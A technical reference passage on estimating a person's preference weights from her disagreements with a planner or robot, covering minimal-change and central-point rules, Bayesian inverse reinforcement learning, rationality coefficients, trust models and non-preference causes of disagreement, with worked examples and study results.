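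An analyst who knows which weights people tend to forget can build this into the distance. Bérczi and colleagues study the weighted bottleneck Hamming distance, which assigns each coefficient a fixed number that applies if the coefficient changes at all, however large the change. The distance is the largest of these numbers among the changed coefficients. This reference's own suggestion is to assign a high number to a penalty displayed on the office wall, so that the estimate would leave that penalty unchanged whenever another change could explain the proposal.

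The rule suits an explanation in which the planner tells the dispatcher that she *may* care less about site 1 and asks whether that's right. It is much less suitable for correcting the planner, because it assumes that the disputed weights are nearly correct and changes them only enough to produce a tie. A planner that adopted the estimate would score its old recommendation and the dispatcher's choice equally, so it could keep recommending the old one.

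### Margins and central points

Other rules choose weights away from the boundary. A maximum-margin rule, which Ng and Russell proposed for whole policies, picks the weights at which the person's action outscores the alternatives by as much as possible. The weights need a fixed scale, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin.

With only one disagreement, the maximum-margin rule gives extreme weights. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the margin w·d is largest when all the weight goes to the feature on which the person's action gains most. The two-site dispatcher would appear to care only about site 2, and the rescuer only about the marked cell. The rule works better when it compares the person's action with several alternatives and maximizes the smallest margin. In the example with actions A, H and C, where H is best for weight ratios between 1.5 and 2, the maximum-margin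 weights are (0.625, 0.375), a ratio of 1.67 (this reference's own calculation).

A central point is a compromise between the extremes. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) defines the circumcenter of a set of cost vectors as the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the set. The circumcenter minimizes the largest possible angle between the estimate and the true cost vector. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, instead propose the incenter, the direction within the set that is furthest in angle from its boundary.

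The two centres guard against different errors. The circumcenter suits someone who trusts the observations but fears that the true weights lie in a far corner of the feasible set. The incenter leaves room on every side, so the observed choice stays optimal even if the boundary is slightly misplaced. If the feasible set is long and thin, the circumcenter can lie very near an edge, where a small error would make it infeasible. The circumcenter can also be hard to find. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even computing the largest angle from a given candidate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They can find the incenter by convex optimization.

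With two features, the feasible set is a range of directions, and both centres are the midpoint of that range. The table below compares their ratios with those of the other rules. The ratios are this reference's own calculations, which count a weight of zero as part of the boundary.

| Rule | Two-site dispatcher, w₁/w₂ | Search robot's user, w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible range | 0 to 2 | 0.671 or more |
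| Minimal change | 2 | 0.671 |
| Central direction | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Maximum margin | 0 | no limit, as the target gets no weight |

These differences affect forecasts. A possible change to tomorrow's plan would add two hours of outage at site 1 and save three at site 2. The dispatcher should approve it if her ratio is below 1.5, but her proposal alone doesn't settle whether it is. The minimal-change estimate predicts that she will refuse, and the central direction predicts that she will approve. If every direction in the feasible range is equally likely, the central prediction is right 89 per cent of the time and the minimal-change prediction 11 per cent (this reference's own calculation). Someone with good evidence that her weights are close to the planner's could reasonably prefer the minimal-change prediction.

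A central point ignores the planner's weights, even when they are informative. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* uses the analytic centre, a central point that keeps its distance from all the constraints at once, and reports solutions that are still very close to the original costs. A simpler compromise is to keep the minimal-change rule but require the person's action to win by some amount m, which replaces g with g + m in the formulas. In the two-site example with m = 1, the L1 estimate becomes (3, 1.75), and the dispatcher strictly prefers her own proposal at those weights. The analyst still has to choose m, because the disagreement doesn't determine it.

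### Changing one weight after a push

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested with people whether it is better for a robot to change one weight or all of them. A robot arm carries a cup beside a person, who pushes the arm down if it carries the cup too high. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. The feature difference d is the feature totals of the bent path minus those of the planned one. The robot then updates its weights and replans the rest of the movement.

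The update chooses the weights that maximize

w·d − ‖w − w₀‖²/(2α),

where ‖·‖ is the L2 distance and α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The expression combines a margin, w·d, with a penalty for moving away from the current weights. Its maximum is at

w = w₀ + αd,

so every weight on which the paths differ changes in proportion to d. This is the same direction as the L2 minimal change, and it arrives at the same point if α = g/(d₁² + … + dₖ²) (this reference's own deduction). Losey and colleagues keep α fixed, so a push can take the weights past the boundary or leave them short of it.

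They call this all-at-once learning. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, updates only the weight of the feature with the largest |dᵢ|. The L1 rule would pick the same weight when no weight reaches zero, but Kraske and colleagues pick it to have something short to say, while Losey and colleagues pick it because they are worried about clumsy pushes. Someone who means to lower the cup may also tilt it, and a robot that learns from every part of the push will conclude that she wants it tilted. Losey and colleagues scale the features to have equal sensitivity, which reduces the problem of units.

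In a simulation, the robot started with one wrong weight, and the simulated person tended to pull the cup towards her body by accident. She corrected the robot in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all its weights at once, and in 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods performed identically.

In their second user study, twelve people each used both methods on two tasks with a real seven-joint robot arm. In one task, only the weight on the cup's height above the table was wrong. In the other, the weight on the cup's orientation was also wrong. The researchers chose the correct weights and showed participants the movement to aim for, so they could compare what the robot learned with a known answer.

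The main measure was how closely the final weights aligned with the correct ones. One-at-a-time learning did better overall (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but its advantage depended on the task (F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). The advantage was significant when both weights were wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when only one was. In the task with one wrong weight, one-at-a-time learning protected the cup's orientation, which had been right from the start, but ended with a significantly larger error in the cup's height, which participants were trying to correct (p < 0.001).

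One-at-a-time learning made fewer updates in the wrong direction, both for orientation (F(1,81) = 44.91) and for height (F(1,81) = 22.02), with p < 0.0001 for each. Participants also thought the robot updated its weights more correctly (p = 0.031) and that they had less to undo (p < 0.01). But they did not push for less time or with less force, and the robot's movements were about equally good overall.

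The study gives qualified support for changing one weight per correction, but no support for assuming that a person who disagrees differs from the planner in only one weight. One-at-a-time learning was most useful when two weights were wrong, because participants could fix height with one push and orientation with another. Losey and colleagues suggest that it helps when there is more to teach, and consider its value unclear for simple tasks. The study had only twelve participants, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds, and the robot had only three features, chosen to be easy to understand.

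A dispatcher's proposal also differs from a push. She picks an assignment deliberately from a list, so her hand can't slip as it can during a push, but her choice may have side effects she never considered, such as leaving a repairer far from tomorrow's first job. If the planner changes the wrong weight after a single proposal, it gets no second correction to fix the mistake.

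## Keeping a probability distribution over the weights

A planner can keep a probability for every weighting it considers possible, rather than settling on one after a single proposal. The person's choice then raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. Ramachandran and Amir developed this approach, known as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, for reward functions in 2007.

The calculation starts from a prior, P(w), which is how probable each weighting was before the person chose. It also needs a model of how likely her choice would be under each weighting, and the usual one is noisily rational choice. When she chooses between her own action and the planner's, and the continuation is fixed, that model becomes

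P(aₕ | w) = 1/(1 + exp(−η w·d)),

where η is the rationality coefficient. If the two actions tie, the probability is one half. It rises towards 1 as her action gets better by the weights w, and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. Bayes' rule then multiplies the two,

P(w | aₕ) ∝ P(aₕ | w) P(w),

and rescales the result to sum to 1. The new distribution is called the posterior.

Like the pairwise condition, this version considers only two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also treat a person's improved version of a robot's path as a choice between the two paths. They warn that the options a person had in mind are often implicit, so an observer can get them wrong. In the earlier example with actions A, H and C, let η be 2. If the person was choosing only between H and A, she would choose H with 98 per cent probability under the weights (1, 0). If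 she was also considering C, that probability falls to 12 per cent, because someone with those weights would prefer C (both figures are this reference's own calculations).

### One recommendation declined

Suppose that a robot recommends protection to someone about to enter a building. Putting it on has a time cost of 1, and going without has an expected health cost of 1.5. The weight on health is w and the weight on time is 1 − w, so a single number describes her priorities. She declines. (The example and all its numbers are this reference's own.)

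Her action saves 1 in time and loses 1.5 in health, so

w·d = (1 − w) − 1.5w = 1 − 2.5w.

The hard condition requires her action to be at least as good as the robot's, which gives w ≤ 0.4. The minimal-change rule would return exactly 0.4 for any planner with a higher weight on health.

With η = 2, the probability that she declines is 73 per cent if w is 0.2, 50 per cent if w is 0.4 and 27 per cent if w is 0.6. With a uniform prior, in which every w from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the posterior mean of w after she declines is about 0.31. About 31 per cent of the posterior probability is on values of w above 0.4, for which declining was a mistake by her own weights.

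The next table repeats the update with two other priors, one that leans towards health and one that leans towards time.

| Prior density | Mean before | Mean after | Above 0.4 before | Above 0.4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.31 | 60% | 31% |
| 2w, favouring health | 0.67 | 0.48 | 84% | 59% |
| 2(1 − w), favouring time | 0.33 | 0.23 | 36% | 18% |

Her refusal lowers the mean in every row, but the posterior means still range from 0.23 to 0.48. An analyst who expected her to care about health would conclude that she probably made a mistake, while one who expected her to care about time would conclude that she probably didn't, and her refusal is not enough to determine which analyst is right.

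A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because its effect depends on the units. If the robot recorded time in units a tenth of the size, protection would take 10 units instead of 1, and the boundary would move from 0.4 to 0.87. Before she has done anything, a uniform prior on the new w would give an 87 per cent chance that declining is sensible, up from 40 per cent.

### The rationality coefficient

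The analyst also has to supply the number η. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, so her choice is no evidence and the posterior equals the prior. As η grows, she makes fewer mistakes and the posterior approaches the hard condition, which Jeon and colleagues derive as the limit. These are the results for the declined protection with a uniform prior.

| η | Posterior mean of w | Probability above 0.4 |
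|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 7% |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0% |

One reason to accept this form of noise is a derivation by Jeon and colleagues. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average. The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes nothing further, is then the noisily rational one, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller η.

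The choice model contains η and w only as a product, so even many choices can't separate η from the scale of the weights. Making the weights sum to 1 removes this ambiguity, but one choice still can't determine η. In the protection example, w = 0.2 with η = 2 and w = 0 with η = 1 both make declining 73 per cent likely. If the analyst looked for the best-fitting pair, w would go to 0 and η would grow without limit, which would describe a person who doesn't care about her health at all and never makes mistakes.

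*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating the coefficient requires a calibration reward, one the analyst already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this approach in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). In a small study, they told seven people to pursue each of five known rewards in a grid world. For each reward, they found the η that made people's choices under the other four most likely, then used it to try to recover the remaining reward. The fitted value worked better than the customary default of 1 when people had to steer with slippery controls. When people only had to say which of two paths was better, they made few mistakes and fitting mattered less.

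A dispatcher could do the same exercise by choosing assignments for an imaginary company with stated penalties. But her η there might differ from her η on a busy afternoon, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt someone else's reward.

If the coefficient η has to be guessed, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low, and their simulations show that guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low. Suppose that a person's true w is 0.6 and she declined protection by mistake. Her true weights make the refusal 27 per cent likely at η = 2 but only 0.7 per cent likely at η = 10, so an analyst who assumes 10 almost rules out the truth. Suppose instead that her true w is 0.2 and she declined for good reason. Using η = 2 when 10 was right lowers the posterior density at the true value from 2.5 to 1.8, which is a small loss (this reference's own calculation).

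One of their arguments for this advice doesn't hold. They claim that if a person never errs, her true reward has the highest likelihood whatever coefficient η the analyst uses. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice model, which also changes with the reward. For example, someone with w = 0.3 is right to decline protection, but the likelihood is highest at w = 0 for any positive η.

### Acting on the distribution

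A planner that has to act can reduce the distribution to one weighting. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), Ramachandran and Amir showed that optimizing for the posterior mean minimizes the expected loss from choosing a wrong policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a plan's expected total reward, averaged over the uncertain weights w, is E[w·μ] = E[w]·μ, where μ is the plan's expected feature totals. The plan that is best at the mean weights is therefore best on average.

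Suppose that going without protection at the next building has an expected health cost of 3. At the posterior mean of 0.31, which allows for a mistake at the first building, the weighted cost is 0.93 without protection and 0.69 with it, so the robot should recommend protection again. Applying the hard condition to the uniform prior would rule out such a mistake and give a mean of 0.20. The weighted costs would then be 0.6 and 0.8, so the robot should recommend going without. Under the posterior with mean 0.31, the probability that she will choose protection this time is 0.55 (this reference's own calculation).

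The mean doesn't show how bad the plan could be if her weights are unusual. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions planners that use the whole distribution to optimize conditional value-at-risk, the average result over a chosen fraction of cases at the bad end, such as the worst 5%.

With one or two weights, an analyst can compute the posterior on a grid. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 candidate rewards. A grid with 20 values for each of five weights would have 3.2 million points, so larger problems need random sampling. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a random walk through the possible rewards and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step takes little computation if the feature expectations are stored, but it is often hard to tell when the walk has run long enough.

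### Trust, acceptance and rejection

People accept most recommendations, but an acceptance is not necessarily evidence that the person shares the planner's weights. She may have trusted the planner and never compared the options herself.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, a paper with Joseph Lyons and Jessie Yang as co-authors, build this into the choice model. A person with trust t, a number between 0 and 1, follows the recommendation with probability t whatever her weights are. Otherwise she makes a noisily rational choice of her own, and q(w) is the probability that she then picks the recommended action anyway. This gives

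P(accept | w) = t + (1 − t)q(w)

P(reject | w) = (1 − t)(1 − q(w)).

When she rejects the advice, the factor 1 − t is the same for every weighting, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. As long as t is below 1, a rejection gives the same evidence about her weights however much she trusts the planner. When she accepts, t is added to the likelihood of every weighting, which brings the likelihoods closer together (this reference's own deduction from their equations).

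In the protection example, a rejection favours w = 0.2 over w = 0.8 by 6.1 to 1 at any level of trust. An acceptance favours w = 0.8 by 3.3 to 1 if trust is zero, but only by 1.14 to 1 if trust is 0.8. With a uniform prior, a rejection lowers the mean of w from 0.50 to 0.31. An acceptance instead raises it to 0.64 if trust is zero, and to 0.52 if trust is 0.8 (this reference's own calculation).

The factor 1 − t cancels only if trust, t, is known from a source other than w. Bhat and Shi asked people to report their trust after every recommendation. They model trust with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. It shifts upwards when the recommended action turns out at least as well as the alternative, and downwards otherwise. The person's weights determine what counts as turning out well, so past successes and failures imply different levels of trust for different weights. If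 a robot had to infer trust from w, 1 − t would therefore no longer cancel.

### Learning the weights during a search

Their experiments used this model in a computer game. A soldier searches a town of 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a recommender advises whether to send in an armoured robot first. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it takes away 5 points of health. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) add in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that participants had 25 minutes and that 23 of the 40 sites held a threat.

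The recommender had one unknown to learn, the participant's weight on health, with the weight on time making up the rest to 1. It updated its distribution after every choice and used the mean as its estimate. Each participant played three missions in varying order, one with each of these strategies:

- The non-learner assumed that the participant had the same weights as itself.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still chose its advice by its own weights.
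- The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used them to choose its advice as well.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning started from an informed prior. Bhat and Shi obtained this prior by running the same algorithm on data from an earlier study and averaging the results, which leaned towards saving health. In the second experiment, with 24 other students, learning started from a uniform prior. The table gives the means.

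| Prior and strategy | Average trust | Trust after last site | Recommendations followed, of 40 | Intention to rely, 1 to 7 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, non-learner | 0.73 | 0.81 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 61.5 |
| Informed, non-adaptive | 0.71 | 0.76 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 60.3 |
| Informed, adaptive | 0.72 | 0.76 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 55.8 |
| Uniform, non-learner | 0.42 | 0.33 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 45.9 |
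| Uniform, non-adaptive | 0.45 | 0.35 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 49.1 |
| Uniform, adaptive | 0.65 | 0.64 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, the strategies did not differ significantly in trust, agreement, workload or performance. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable.

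With the uniform prior, average trust differed between the strategies (F(2,46) = 14.161, p < 0.001). Participants trusted the adaptive learner more than the non-learner (p < 0.001) or the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.003). They also followed more of its advice, felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Measured performance, a mix of remaining health and time weighted by each participant's stated preference, did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues think participants had enough information to decide well without the recommender.

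Participants followed 35.6 recommendations from the adaptive learner that started with a uniform prior, about as many as in any of the informed conditions. Learning over 40 choices seems to have made up for most of what the prior lacked, although trust remained somewhat lower and the two experiments had different participants. A planner with a single disagreement has much less to learn from, so its position is closer to that of the recommender at the first site.

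A weak comparison may also explain part of the gain in the second experiment. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on 12 students, found a similar advantage for adapting. In that study, the uniform prior also set the weights of the two strategies that didn't adapt. If the same was true for the 24 students, those strategies gave health and time equal weight, while most people in this task cared more about health. The adaptive learner would then have beaten advice that suited few of the participants.

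Neither experiment tested whether the estimated weights were accurate. They measured trust, agreement, workload and performance, and a recommender can do well on all four with inaccurate weights if those weights lead to the right advice. The task was also the easiest case for this kind of inference, with one unknown weight and two actions, whereas the dispatcher has four independent ratios and 16 assignments.

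### Evidence from silence

A dispatcher who could overrule the planner but says nothing has also provided evidence, though it may be weak. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a person who watches a robot and can take over at any moment. She has to decide before seeing what the robot will do next, so she relies on what she expects it to do. The probability that she steps in is

P(step in) = Σₐ πₕ(a) Φ(Q(a) − Q̂ − c).

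Here πₕ(a) is the probability that she would take action a if she is noisily rational, Q(a) is the value of that action to her, and Q̂ is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot. The number c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. She is likely to step in only if the value of her own action exceeds Q̂ by clearly more than c.

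The people with w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 show how much can be inferred from silence. Suppose each would take the better action by her own weights. Both expect the robot to use protection, so the first would gain 0.5 by stepping in and the second would gain nothing. If stepping in carries a penalty of 0.1, the first stays silent with probability 0.34 and the second with probability 0.54, so silence favours w = 0.8 by about 1.6 to 1. With a penalty of 2, both nearly always stay silent, and the ratio falls to 1.05 to 1.

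If both had expected the robot to go without protection, only the person with w = 0.8 would have a reason to step in. Silence would then favour w = 0.2 by 2.9 to 1, whatever the robot did (this reference's calculations from their model). A planner that doesn't know what the person expected could therefore update in the wrong direction.

Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to improve a robot's policy and don't estimate reward weights. They train one neural network for the policy and another for the person's expectations, on moments with and without interventions. In one test, a real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, which the initial policy could not do. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the other imitation methods they tried improved little. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better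 than always guessing "no intervention", and better than a neural network trained to classify them. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people accurately predict what the robot will do, and leave open what happens when people don't.

A dispatcher usually sees the planner's recommendation before she responds, so her expectations matter less than those of someone watching a robot arm move. How hard it is to object still matters. Overruling the planner may take one click, or it may take a form and an argument with a manager. If it takes a form and an argument, approvals are weak evidence about anyone's weights.

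People who work alongside a robot also reveal their weights through how they do their own part of the job. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passes pizza ingredients to a person, who assembles the pizza and can press a button to approve or reject what the robot does. The person might prefer to add the cheese before the sauce, or to have only one ingredient on the table at a time. In simulation, the average error in the weights was 0.15 when the robot learned from both actions and button presses, compared with 0.24 from actions alone and 0.25 from button presses alone. The error rose when the robot assumed the wrong rationality coefficient for the person's actions.

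With 21 real participants, the evidence was much weaker. The errors were 0.85 for both sources, 0.91 for actions alone and 1.01 for buttons alone, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot choices predicted from the learned weights conflicted with the participant's preferences slightly less often when the robot learned from actions alone (33 per cent) than when it used both sources (36 per cent).

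### Where the posterior repeats the prior

A posterior shows how much ambiguity remains, which a single estimate can't do, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The likelihood of the person's choice depends on the weights only through w·d. If two weightings have the same w·d, observing her choice multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probability is the same as in the prior.

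In the second search-and-rescue case, the two plans never differed on cell 1. If the prior treats the four weights as independent, the posterior for cell 1's weight is the same as its prior. A prior that links the weights can shift that distribution, for example because the user seems to care more about cells in general. The shift comes from the link the analyst assumed, since the user's path contains no evidence about cell 1.

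Observing more choices doesn't help in a direction of the weights about which none of them gives information. In the wage-and-fuel example, suppose unlimited data establish that five times the wage weight plus twice the fuel weight is exactly 7. If the prior was uniform from 0 to 2 for each weight, the posterior mean is 1 for both. If the prior for fuel was instead uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior mean is 1.2 for wages and 0.5 for fuel (this reference's own calculation).

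Noise in the person's choices does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that knowing a complete noisily rational policy leaves exactly as much ambiguity about the reward as knowing the optimal advantage function, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one in its state. Even after observing the whole policy, a Bayesian analyst would rely on the prior to choose among rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

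A narrow posterior can come from a narrow prior. An analyst who reports that a dispatcher's weight on fuel is "between 0.4 and 0.6 with 95 per cent probability" should also report the 95 per cent range from before her proposal. If that range was already 0.4 to 0.6, her proposal did not narrow it. Rerunning the update with two or three priors that sensible colleagues might hold also exposes this problem, and takes seconds if the feature expectations are stored.

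The probabilities also depend on the choice model. In the protection example, the 31 per cent probability left above 0.4 was calculated with a model in which people slip at random, and a bad choice is less likely the more reward it gives up. That model doesn't cover someone who errs in the same direction every time, or who declined because she had seen the building was empty.

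## Disagreements that do not come from the weights

All the estimates so far take μ, the expected consequences of each action, from the planner. If the person expects different consequences, or doesn't look as far ahead, the calculation can account for her action only by changing w, so it returns weights she doesn't hold. Each alternative cause of disagreement distorts the estimated weights in its own way, and most leave a sign that an analyst can look for.

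### Different information

In the two-site example, splitting the repairers adds two hours of outage at site 1 and saves four at site 2. With weights of (3, 1), the planner sends both to site 1. Suppose the dispatcher has telephoned site 1 and now thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that its fault is real. She expects splitting to add one hour there, which counts for 3 under the planner's weights, and to save four at site 2, which counts for 4. She should therefore split the repairers even if her weights are the same as the planner's. An analyst who used the planner's belief about the fault would still raise the estimate of her weight on site 2 from 1 to 1.5 (this reference's calculation).

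If p is the probability she gives to the fault, she prefers to split when 2pw₁ ≤ 4w₂. Since p and w₁ affect her choice only through their product, halving p has the same effect as halving w₁, her weight on site 1.

The standard dynamic discrete choice model draws its hidden values afresh for every choice, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call restrictive, so those values can't represent this kind of information. News about site 1 lasts all afternoon and pushes every decision in the same direction, so it looks much more like a preference than noise.

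Hindsight is the extreme example, and it explains the user's path in the first search-and-rescue case from 2024. The planner's weights there are 3 for a marked cell and 500 for the target. The user draws her path after the robot has found the target. Kraske and colleagues report that her path would have earned a discounted reward of 334.2 in this run, compared with 270.2 for the robot's search.

Both totals fit a discount factor of 0.95. The user's path reaches the marked cell after four moves and the target after eight, which gives 3 × 0.95⁴ + 500 × 0.95⁸ = 334.2. The robot missed the marked cell and found the target after twelve moves, which gives 500 × 0.95¹² = 270.2. With the target's location known, the feature difference is (0.815, 0.123). Both entries favor her path, so it scores higher under any non-negative weights that are not both zero, including the planner's (this reference's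 own reconstruction).

The earlier calculation, which required her to value the marked cell about 112 times as highly as the planner does relative to the target, used the belief from before the search, when the target could have been anywhere. A change of belief accounts for the path much more easily. If she thought there was at least a 78 per cent chance that the target was in that corner, and the remaining probability was spread evenly over the grid, her path would be as good as the robot's policy at the planner's own weights. (This is also this reference's own calculation. It keeps the robot's policy fixed and treats its one run as typical for a target in that corner.)

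The timing of the person's proposal is the obvious sign that she had information the planner lacked. Her path also suggests this, because it passes through only nine of the 25 cells but is a shortest route to the place where the target turned out to be. The analyst can check by recalculating the values of both actions with the information she had. If her action then has the higher value under the planner's weights, the disagreement is no evidence that her weights are different. Kraske and colleagues suggest beginning the explanation for this user with the uncertainty, by telling her that the robot's policy finds the target about twice as often over all possible locations.

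### A wrong model of what actions do

People can have the same information about the present and still disagree about what an action will achieve. Suppose site 1 has a coolant fault and is about to incur its penalty of 250. In the dispatch simulation, repairer 1 always fixes a coolant fault, while repairer 2 fixes it nine times in ten and costs 1 less in wages. The dispatcher wants the best chance of a repair, but she has mixed the two up and sends repairer 2. By the planner's figures, her choice adds 25 to the expected penalty to save 1 in wages. If the other weights stay at 1, her weight on site 1 can't be more than 0.04 (this reference's own calculation). A weight that low implies that she hardly cares about site 1, even though she chose repairer 2 because she does.

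In *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human Robot Teams*, Zhang warns that inverse reinforcement learning may recover the opposite of what biased people prefer. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report that people's feedback reflects what they believe about an environment as well as what they want, and that standard methods can treat a misconception as a preference.

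A misconception's effect on the inferred reward depends on how much it changes behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates people who underestimate the chance that a move will go astray, then infers their rewards as if they had the chance right. The error in the inferred reward closely follows the gap between what the simulated people do and what the analyst's model predicts. This is reassuring when the analyst has many observations and the misconception leaves most of them unaffected, but not when the analyst has just one disagreement, which the misconception may have produced.

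In the second search-and-rescue case, the user is mistaken about what the robot can do. The paper's figures imply that cell 1, which she wanted it to visit, is eight moves from the start, so the return trip needs 16 units of battery, but the robot has 12. It has to stop after six moves (this reference's own deduction).

Because neither plan reaches cell 1, the L1 rule instead raised the weight on cell 3 from 1 to about 94. An explanation based on this estimate would focus on how much the user cares about cell 3, which she never mentioned.

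An analyst could instead evaluate the path as she imagined it, with enough battery to finish. The feature difference becomes (0.451, −0.202, 0.330, −0.254), and the L1 rule raises the weight on cell 1 from 3 to about 56 (this reference's own calculation). That estimate concerns the right cell but is still hard to believe, perhaps because she never compared the cell with the target.

The expectation for reaching the battery limit is 0.559 on the user's path and 0.346 under the planner's policy, but this feature has zero weight in the reward, so changing the weights on the cells and the target can't account for what went wrong. Kraske and colleagues instead suggest first telling the user that the battery makes cell 1 unreachable under either policy.

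Two patterns in d suggest a mistake of this kind. In the first, the entry for the feature the person says she wants is zero or has the wrong sign. In the second, her action is worse on every feature that differs, so only zero weights on those features could explain her choice. In both cases, it is better to ask what she expects the action to do than what her priorities are.

### A feature missing from the list

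Suppose the dispatcher splits the repairers because she promised the owner of site 2 a visit today. Let v be the weight she gives to keeping the promise and m the difference between the two actions on that feature. She prefers her own action when

w·d + vm ≥ 0,

but an analyst who doesn't know about the promise tests only w·d ≥ 0. With the planner's weights, w·d is −2. If the promise is worth 3 to her, the total is 1 and she splits. The analyst raises her weight on site 2 to 1.5, and a planner that adopted this weight would overvalue site 2 on every day when she has promised nothing (this reference's own example).

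Rawat and Rust recount a 2010 argument by Ziebart and colleagues that any list of features will leave out something the expert cared about. The omission becomes visible when a person reverses her choice even though d is the same. If she splits the repairers today and sends both to site 1 tomorrow, with the same hours at stake, no fixed weights on those hours can explain both choices unless the two actions tie.

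An analyst can explain any action by inventing a missing feature and making vm large enough. The explanation is worth accepting only if the person can name the feature. Ideally, the explanation also predicts another of her choices.

### Shallow planning and mistakes

A person who plans only to the end of the day leaves out consequences that the planner counts. Suppose the dispatcher's assignment saves an hour at site 2 today but leaves a repairer so far away that site 1 is down for two more hours tomorrow. The planner's feature difference is (−2, 1), so the dispatcher seems to value an hour at site 2 at least twice as highly as an hour at site 1. If she considered only today, she saw a difference of (0, 1), and her choice tells us almost nothing about her weights.

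Steeper discounting has a similar effect. For the same weight on a consequence eight steps ahead, someone who multiplies by 0.7 at each step values it at about 9 per cent of what a planner that multiplies by 0.95 would (both examples are this reference's own). The resulting estimates are recognizable because they depend on how late a consequence arrives instead of on what it is. The analyst can also rerun the comparison with the planner's own weights and a shorter horizon. If the person's action wins with a one-step horizon and loses with a five-step horizon, shallow planning is a likely cause.

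People can also be wrong about their own abilities. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who models her as noisily rational can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes she overvalues the short term might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

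In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on how often people's corrections are worse than they intend, even when nobody disputes the goal. Eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They took over with a hand controller whenever they thought it was failing or making no progress. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, around 40,000 of them under human control.

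The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its action values to estimate how many more steps the task would take after each action. On average, the task would take 3.16 times as many further steps after a person's takeover action as after the reference policy's best action, compared with 1.91 times as many for demonstrations that people recorded in advance. Of the takeovers, 83.0 per cent made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1 per cent moved away from the goal.

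Inferring weights depends most on comparing the person's action with the robot's. The person's action had the higher value in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The condition w·d ≥ 0 would therefore have been wrong for roughly 30 to 48 per cent of them, even though the person and the robot were working towards the same result. An analyst who began with even odds that the person's action was better should have raised them only to between 1.07 and 2.3 to 1 after seeing a takeover (this reference's own calculation).

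Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, and that the value of the robot's current action was almost the same whether they stepped in or not. On held-out data, a model based on stalled progress identified 61 per cent of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on the quality of the current action, although both raised many false alarms. Comparing a takeover with the robot's latest action may therefore miss what the person was objecting to. People also sometimes disagreed with the robot because they had a different method in mind, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right, and this kind of disagreement may have nothing to do with any weight.

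These figures probably overstate the problem for a dispatcher, who picks an assignment from a list, while the participants had to steer an arm. The reference values also reward only finishing the task soon, so someone who moved slowly out of caution would count as making a mistake. The study had only eight participants, but it does show that a person can share a machine's goal, overrule it, and still choose the worse action. A dispatcher's slip is usually easy to detect, because she will withdraw it if the planner shows her both actions again with their expected consequences.

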